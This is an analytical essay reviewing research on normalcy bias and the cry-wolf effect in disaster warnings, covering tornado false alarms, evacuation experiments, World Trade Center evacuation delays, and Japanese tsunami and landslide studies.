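If people discount warnings rationally, they should respond less after earlier warnings have proved false, a pattern called the cry-wolf effect. American tornado warnings are a natural place to look for it. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that 74 per cent of these warnings over five years were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. Even a correct warning is little guide to whether any one house will be hit. Warnings also take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. For one household, though, an hour in the basement is a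 minor loss compared with being killed, so the threshold for taking shelter should be very low.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. This evidence that false alarms matter is strong but indirect, because casualty records do not show who heard a warning or how they responded.

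Within a month of each event, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms responded differently to warnings, in line with a false-alarm effect. But a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. This is odd if people were discounting warnings because of their record, since they would need some idea of that record to do so. People disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm, which may explain the mismatch. They may have remembered warnings that came to nothing without calling them false.

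In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Most of the earlier research on tornadoes, hurricanes and floods that Trainor and colleagues review found no cry-wolf effect either.

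LeClerc and Joslyn's 2015 experiment was a more controlled test. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and the advice they received was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions, which would be unlikely if participants had merely assumed that all was well.

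In Japan, 46.7 per cent of people evacuated in response to the tsunami warning after an earthquake off the Kuril Islands in November 2006, but only 31.8 per cent did after the next Kuril warning, in January 2007. A fixed tendency to disbelieve warnings would not explain the drop, though two warnings are too few to rule out other differences between the two days. A defender of normalcy bias could answer that the first warning had made warnings seem part of ordinary life. Normalcy bias and rational discounting would then both predict a fall, and researchers would have to ask whether people lost more trust than one uneventful warning justified. The justified loss would be almost nothing for someone who already knew that an alarm is wrong nine times in ten.

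People can follow the odds fairly well when they can see them. Carlson, Alderson and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation*, put 50 students through 47 simulated disasters of up to a minute each. A screen showed the current chance of a strike, and students lost points if they stayed and the disaster hit, or if they left and it missed. Few left while the chance was low, and the rate of departure then rose steeply. Carlson and colleagues fitted this with a Hill function, an S-shaped curve that behaves almost like a threshold when it is steep:

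r(p) = r_max × pⁿ / (kⁿ + pⁿ)

Here r is the rate at which people still at home leave when the chance of a strike is p, and r_max is the highest such rate. The rate is half of r_max when p = k, and n sets how steeply it rises with p. When the shelter had fewer beds, students left at lower strike probabilities.

The students made mistakes both by staying too long and by leaving too early. Several of the lowest scorers rarely left, but the student who left most often also finished near the bottom, after repeatedly leaving too early. In some runs with room for everyone and a known finishing time, the best plan was to wait until the last moment, yet many students left about halfway through. This does not look like a general tendency to stay. But the students never had to decide whether a noise was a landslide or a lorry, because the screen gave them the probability. If normalcy bias affects how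 people interpret ambiguous signs, this experiment could not test for it.

### Hazards with no record

The invented town had a long record of floods and alarms, but no such record exists for a disaster that has never happened. Some writers on human extinction call the failure to prepare for such a disaster normalcy bias. Without a base rate, the calculation can give almost any answer. If the chance of a flood on a rainy night were 10 per cent instead of 1, the same alarm would mean a 54 per cent chance of a flood. If the chance on a rainy night were 1 in 10,000, the alarm would mean a chance of about 0.1 per cent. The alarm's error rates would also be unknown, since it would never have been tested in a real disaster.

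Two people who start from different base rates for disaster can hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree. If the one who expects disaster calls the other biased, they are assuming that their own base rate is right, which is the point in dispute. The sceptic makes the same kind of assumption by calling the other an alarmist.

The size of the possible loss sometimes settles what to do even when people disagree about the probability. If the loss would be 1,000 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily, someone who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 before the alarm should still leave after it, though only just, while someone who put it at 1 in 100,000 should stay. The size of the loss can't settle every case, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe so large that the slightest chance of it would justify any precaution.

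Critics can fault a sceptic's reasoning without assuming that the danger is real. If a flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, there is a 37 per cent chance that a century will pass without one. A person who concludes from a century without floods that they cannot happen has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is. But a low estimate alone does not show that someone made this mistake, since another person could reach the same figure by surveying the river.

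## How well the evidence supports normalcy bias

The most quoted figure about normalcy bias is the share of people who show it in a disaster, usually given as 70 or 80 per cent. An online encyclopaedia gives about 80 per cent and cites a 2013 Gizmodo article, but that article gives about 70. According to the article, these people move dazedly through their normal activities, while 10 to 15 per cent "freak out" and another 10 to 15 per cent act appropriately. The article lists four publications at the end but does not link the figure to any of them.

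### Where the 70 and 80 per cent come from

Three of the four publications are unlikely sources for such a figure. *The continuity principle* (1994), by Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, the two Israeli reserve officers, defines the bias and proposes a principle for helping victims. *Natural Risk and Civil Protection* (1995) is an edited volume. Iware Matsuda's 1993 article examines deaths in the April 1991 Bangladesh cyclone, and one storm could not show how people behave in disasters generally.

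The fourth, a magazine article by Ripley (2005) called *How to Get Out Alive*, does contain a figure of 70 per cent, but it measures milling. At least 70 per cent of World Trade Center survivors spoke with other people before leaving. Ripley opens with Elia Zedeno, who was on the 73rd floor when she felt the tower lurch. She grabbed her desk, shouted "What's happening?" and wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. She would hardly have needed that reassurance if she had believed nothing was wrong.

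Gizmodo's three groups look more like the estimates of John Leach, a British psychologist who studies survival. Leach suggested that roughly three-quarters of people in a sudden emergency are stunned and bewildered, while small minorities stay calm or do something that makes matters worse. The psychiatrist James Tyhurst published a similar division in 1951. These rough estimates come from accounts of disasters such as fires and shipwrecks, and they describe people already caught up in the event, not a household that hears a flood warning on the radio. They also describe people who are stunned, which is not the same as disbelieving that there is a threat.

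The claim that the brain needs eight to ten seconds to take in something new also reached popular accounts through Ripley's article. In *Why People 'Freeze' in an Emergency* (2004), Leach similarly argued that people can choose between responses they already know in a second or two, but need at least eight to ten seconds to put together a new one, and longer under threat. If they run out of time, they freeze. His theory explains freezing by the time it takes to produce an action, so it doesn't require people to think that life is going on as usual. After two aircraft collided at Tenerife in 1977, uninjured passengers sat watching the flames approach for a minute, according to Gizmodo, and Leach's theory might explain part of that delay.

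None of these sources measured a bias, which would require comparing what people believed about the danger with what the information available to them supported.

### Yamori's critique

Katsuya Yamori, a disaster psychologist at Kyoto University, thinks there is a more basic problem than bad statistics. He accepts that the concept has helped researchers identify over-optimistic decisions, but argues that they have mistaken something people construct after an event for a state of mind people were in during it. He attributes this mistake to the assumptions observers make when they explain behaviour before and after an alert.

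A hypothetical case shows how an interview after a disaster could mistake indecision for normalcy bias. A resident hears a landslide warning at ten in the evening. She looks at the slope, rings her sister, puts her shoes by the door and decides to wait an hour. Nobody knows yet whether the slope will fail, and she has not formed a view. It fails at eleven. An interviewer later asks why she did not evacuate, and she replies that she must have thought she would be all right. The interviewer records this as her belief at ten o'clock and calls it normalcy bias. If the slope had held, nobody would have asked, and her decision to wait would have seemed prudent.

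Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened than it was before, can affect the interviewer too. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely than others did, whichever ending they were given. An investigator who knows that the slope failed will likewise tend to find the warning clearer than it was.

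Residents' memories can also shift. In a January 2021 panel survey in Japan, many people remembered being less afraid of the coronavirus in January 2020 than they had reported at the time. Such errors would make normalcy bias look stronger in retrospect. But the pandemic developed slowly, and people recalling a landslide could instead overestimate how afraid they were.

Yamori's alternative is the "co-construction of social reality". Seiji Kondo, a journalist who wrote a doctoral thesis on disaster reporting at Kyoto University, explains it by distinguishing information, which is supposed to mean the same thing to everyone who receives it, from reality, which is what people treat as significant in their daily lives. Residents, officials, the media and experts produce this reality together. Quarantelli had already argued that residents work out together whether a message is a warning. In Yamori's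 account, the people who send the message take part too. On this view, residents help settle what a message means, so it is a mistake to ask why they failed to respond to a fixed message.

Kondo reviews a survey taken after a 2003 earthquake off Miyagi. In the port of Ofunato, 63 per cent of respondents said they had wanted to hear sooner whether a tsunami was coming, compared with 34 per cent in Sendai. People who wanted to know this had not simply assumed that all was well, although they were answering after the event.

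In a 2016 keynote lecture, Yamori described a case in which inaction came from believing a forecast too completely. In March 2012 the Japanese government announced that a worst-case tsunami could reach 34.4 metres at Kuroshio, a town on the Pacific coast. An elderly resident who walked with a stick wrote a poem in which her son tells her that he will die with her if the wave comes. Over the next year and a half, town staff visited each household and held workshops, eventually about 900 of them. She then wrote a second poem, about going to an evacuation drill. When an earthquake shook the town at two in the morning in March 2014, she and many others evacuated, even though the broadcaster NHK reported within four minutes that there was no danger of a tsunami.

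Before the workshops, an observer could easily have mistaken her despair for normalcy bias. The story is weaker as evidence for co-construction, because the town also built new shelters in the same period, which may have given her a practical reason for hope. Yamori (2019), in *Evacuating actively, passively, or a middle-voiced approach*, extends the argument to responsibility. He objects to explanations that assign the will to evacuate, and the blame for not evacuating, entirely to one person or organisation.

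His claim that the bias is weak during an alert is also about what people think at the time, so interviews after the event cannot confirm it or its opposite. To test it, researchers would need to record people's beliefs between the warning and the outcome.

### Explaining inaction by inaction

Normalcy bias is a circular explanation when the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For example, someone might say that residents stayed because they had normalcy bias, then cite the fact that they stayed as evidence of the bias. Osanai comes close to this when he presents the low evacuation rate after landslide warnings as a case of normalcy bias, though he also offers another interpretation of the figure.

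In September 2011, after that year's tsunami, Yoshiaki Hashimoto and colleagues surveyed a random sample of people in Sendai. Hashimoto reported in a Japanese journal of mass communication in 2013 that only 8 per cent had thought a catastrophic tsunami could happen. Households with small children, elderly people or people in need of care often had not expected one, and Hashimoto took this as a sign of "deep normalcy bias" among those who would have most trouble evacuating.

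Hashimoto uses people's beliefs as evidence of bias, which is better than using their failure to leave. But those beliefs look biased because the tsunami came. Hashimoto would have to show that people had good reason to expect it beforehand, and some of his findings suggest they did not. Warnings had failed to reach 31.8 per cent of those who did not expect a catastrophic tsunami. The first official forecast for Miyagi was 6 metres. The warning of waves over 10 metres went out after the water had run up more than 30 metres on part of the coast, and the population did not receive it. A household that had heard no warning, or only the early one, may have underestimated the wave for the same reason the forecasters did.

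This circular reasoning is easy to avoid in principle. If researchers measured people's expectations before a disaster and those expectations predicted who left late, normalcy bias would explain something beyond the behaviour that suggested it.

### Attempts to measure it

Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, made one of the few direct attempts to test for normalcy bias. They gave an online questionnaire to 710 adults in Tokyo, aged from their twenties to their sixties, and concluded that the bias can occur even in an event that lasts for months. How infectious people thought the virus was, how much risk they saw in the outside world and how safe they felt were related to different responses, including anger at infected people, stress, depression and a failure to restrict their own activities. The study also followed up on behaviour two months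 later, so its data did not all come from one point in time.

If normalcy bias means playing down inconvenient information, as in the University of Tsukuba's project, feeling safe is not enough to show it. A healthy 25-year-old who worked from home in Tokyo might have felt safe and been right. The questionnaire measures only perceived risk unless a researcher compares each person's estimate with a reasonable one for someone of the same age, health and habits. Without that comparison, optimism bias or an accurate judgement could produce the same answers.

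Recent work on earthquakes has the same difficulty. Japan's early warning system sends alerts to phones from a few seconds to tens of seconds before strong shaking arrives. *Effects of Disaster Literacy Factors on People's Reaction* (Ohtomo, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2022 survey of 491 people who remembered receiving an alert. Thirteen per cent did nothing, 52 per cent stayed still or looked for information, and 35 per cent took physical action, such as getting under a table.

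In the study by Ohtomo and colleagues, people who expected a major earthquake in their area had about 1.8 times the odds of a more active response, though the plausible range ran from almost no difference to about three times. The figure was similar for people whose families had been through a disaster. People who had prepared more at home also responded more actively, but having seen a hazard map made no clear difference. This gives some support to the idea that expecting life to go on as usual slows people down. However, the researchers counted anyone who did not know the term "active fault" as not expecting an earthquake, which mixes ignorance with disbelief. Respondents were also recalling past earthquakes, so some may have prepared only after an alert made a strong impression on them.

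Daimon, Miyamae and Wang reviewed 474 Japanese papers, published between 2010 and 2020, on how individuals protect themselves from natural hazards. They sorted the mental factors in this research into eight kinds, including risk perception, anxiety, knowledge and memory, but normalcy bias is not one of them. They also found that these factors had paradoxical relations with what people did, so even a good measure of the bias might predict behaviour poorly.

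### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) comes closest to a controlled experiment on normalcy bias. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke began coming through a wall vent. The experimenters watched for six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent did. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who shrugged and carried on writing, only 10 per cent did. In groups of three real participants, somebody reported the smoke in 38 per cent of cases. If three people had each acted as they would have alone, the chance that at least one would report it was

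1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 0.98

The presence of other people therefore had a very large effect. A general tendency to explain danger away cannot account for the difference, because the experimenters drew the students from the same population and showed them the same smoke. Status quo bias cannot account for it either, since carrying on with the questionnaire was the default in every condition. No group had a history of false alarms that could have made it more doubtful than another.

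But the interviews afterwards offer some support for normalcy bias. Students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully. These interpretations are very close to what Quarantelli originally meant by the term. The experiment suggests that people do interpret smoke this way and that calm companions encourage it. It does not show whether this is a bias, because seeing two people ignore smoke is some evidence that the smoke is harmless.

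Something similar seems to have happened on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, where an arson attack killed about 200 people in February 2003. In a 2020 presentation on evacuation psychology, Keiei Shi of Kanto Gakuin University describes a young man who was photographed sitting in the smoky carriage. He had not imagined that the fire was so serious, and he kept still because everyone else did. When somebody shouted "Fire!", he broke a window and escaped. It is impossible to tell from one survivor's account how much of his delay came from his own misjudgement and how much from the influence of the other passengers.

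### Delay in the World Trade Center

There is much more data on the towers. People in the packed stairwells knew that they were in danger, according to Scientific American's *Crowd Control*, so the relevant delay is the time before they set off, not the time they spent on the stairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which interviewed 803 survivors, reported that half the occupants of the north tower up to the 76th floor had started to leave within three minutes. Half of those between there and the impact zone had started within five minutes.

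People nearest the impact left later than others, even though they had the clearest signs of danger. If people were slow because they mistook the signs for ordinary life, those nearest the impact should have left first. Erica Kuligowski and Dennis Mileti, who modelled the same interviews in 2009, linked longer delays to looking for information and to doing things before leaving, such as collecting belongings or helping others. People near the impact had more to find out and deal with because of the damage around them.

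Past false alarms are a poor explanation for delay in a tower that an aircraft had just hit. That explanation is harder to rule out in the south tower, where many people at first knew only that something had happened next door. At about nine o'clock, shortly before the second aircraft struck, an announcement told them that their building was safe and they could return to their offices, so those who went back were following instructions. The interviews do not rule out normalcy bias in the first moments, when Zedeno was hoping to hear that everything was fine. They also leave out everyone who died, some of whom may have delayed the longest.

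### Messages in Hiroshima

After landslides killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the prefecture put great effort into disaster education. Ohtake (2021) reports in *Can nudges save lives?* that the share of residents who had checked their shelter and evacuation route rose from 13.2 per cent in 2015 to 57.2 per cent in 2018. But only 0.74 per cent evacuated in the heavy rains of 2018.

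Not knowing where to go is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people stayed, but the figure needs careful interpretation. In neighbouring Okayama, a household survey after the same rains found that 48 per cent of people who knew of the evacuation order had stayed at home and 20 per cent had taken no evacuation action, so at least 32 per cent took some action. Much of the gap between the two figures probably depends on which people each percentage is based on and whether a night at a relative's house counts as evacuation.

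Ohtake and colleagues surveyed 5,598 Hiroshima residents in March 2019 and gave each person one of six messages at random. The control message was the prefecture's usual advice about learning from past disasters. Two others said that people tend to leave when those around them leave. One of these added that by evacuating "you can save the lives of people close to you", and the other added that staying puts lives at risk.

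With the control message, 23.2 per cent said they would go to a shelter if officials advised it. The message about saving lives raised this to 35.7 per cent, and the one about putting lives at risk raised it to 39.5 per cent. Neither message included new information about how likely a landslide was, so intentions depend on more than beliefs about the hazard. Any account that relies on those beliefs alone, whether it appeals to normalcy bias or optimism bias, has trouble explaining this.

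Stating an intention is also easier than acting on it. Eight months later, 4,254 people answered a follow-up survey. Those who had seen the life-saving message were somewhat more likely to keep supplies, but no message had affected who evacuated early. Of 4,214 respondents, 1,882 had received an alert at level 3 or above, and only 101 had left home in advance. Even if all 101 had received such an alert, they would make up only about 5 per cent of those alerted. Ohtake notes that there had been no major disaster in those months and few calls to evacuate, so many of those who stayed may have judged correctly.

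Ohtake's explanations for why people stayed do not include normalcy bias. He suggests that people put off leaving when the moment comes, or that they see evacuation as a certain loss and prefer to risk an uncertain one. He also allows that some decided rationally to stay. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody asked residents during the rain how much danger they thought they were in.

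### What a defender can say

Much of this evidence is poor because researchers cannot set fire to an occupied building or flood a town to see what people believe. An ethics committee today might well refuse even the smoke-filled room experiment. Researchers have to rely on drills, simulations and survivors' memories, and the evidence for every rival explanation is limited in the same way. The lack of a clean demonstration is therefore weaker evidence against normalcy bias than it would be in a field where experiments were easy.

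The available accounts also agree on a good deal. *How to recognize cognitive biases in risk perception in case of disasters*, a Japanese review, describes many events in which people misjudged the risk and failed to leave in time. Survivors of fires, tsunamis and terrorist attacks describe looking for an innocent explanation first. Hindsight may exaggerate this pattern but probably doesn't explain it entirely, since the students in the smoke-filled room gave innocent explanations soon after seeing the smoke, without any disaster to look back on. This evidence reasonably supports the narrow version of the idea, that people at first interpret ambiguous signs as ordinary. It does not support applying the idea to people who ignore a clear warning, or who believe the warning but stay anyway.

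The label may also be useful in training, whatever its scientific standing. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers advises people who catch themselves thinking "I'll be all right" to ask whether this is normalcy bias. That quick question could prompt someone to check the river. Trainers could test whether the label helps by giving every household in a district the same drill, teaching the label to only half of them, and comparing how quickly each group responds in the next unannounced exercise.

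Some of the best advice in such training does not need the term "normalcy bias". Miyagi Prefecture's teaching text reports that people stayed put during the Kuril tsunami warning of January 2007 because, they said, the tsunami after the previous warning had been minor. Without telling pupils that this memory was wrong, the text advises them to leave anyway and to be glad if no tsunami comes.
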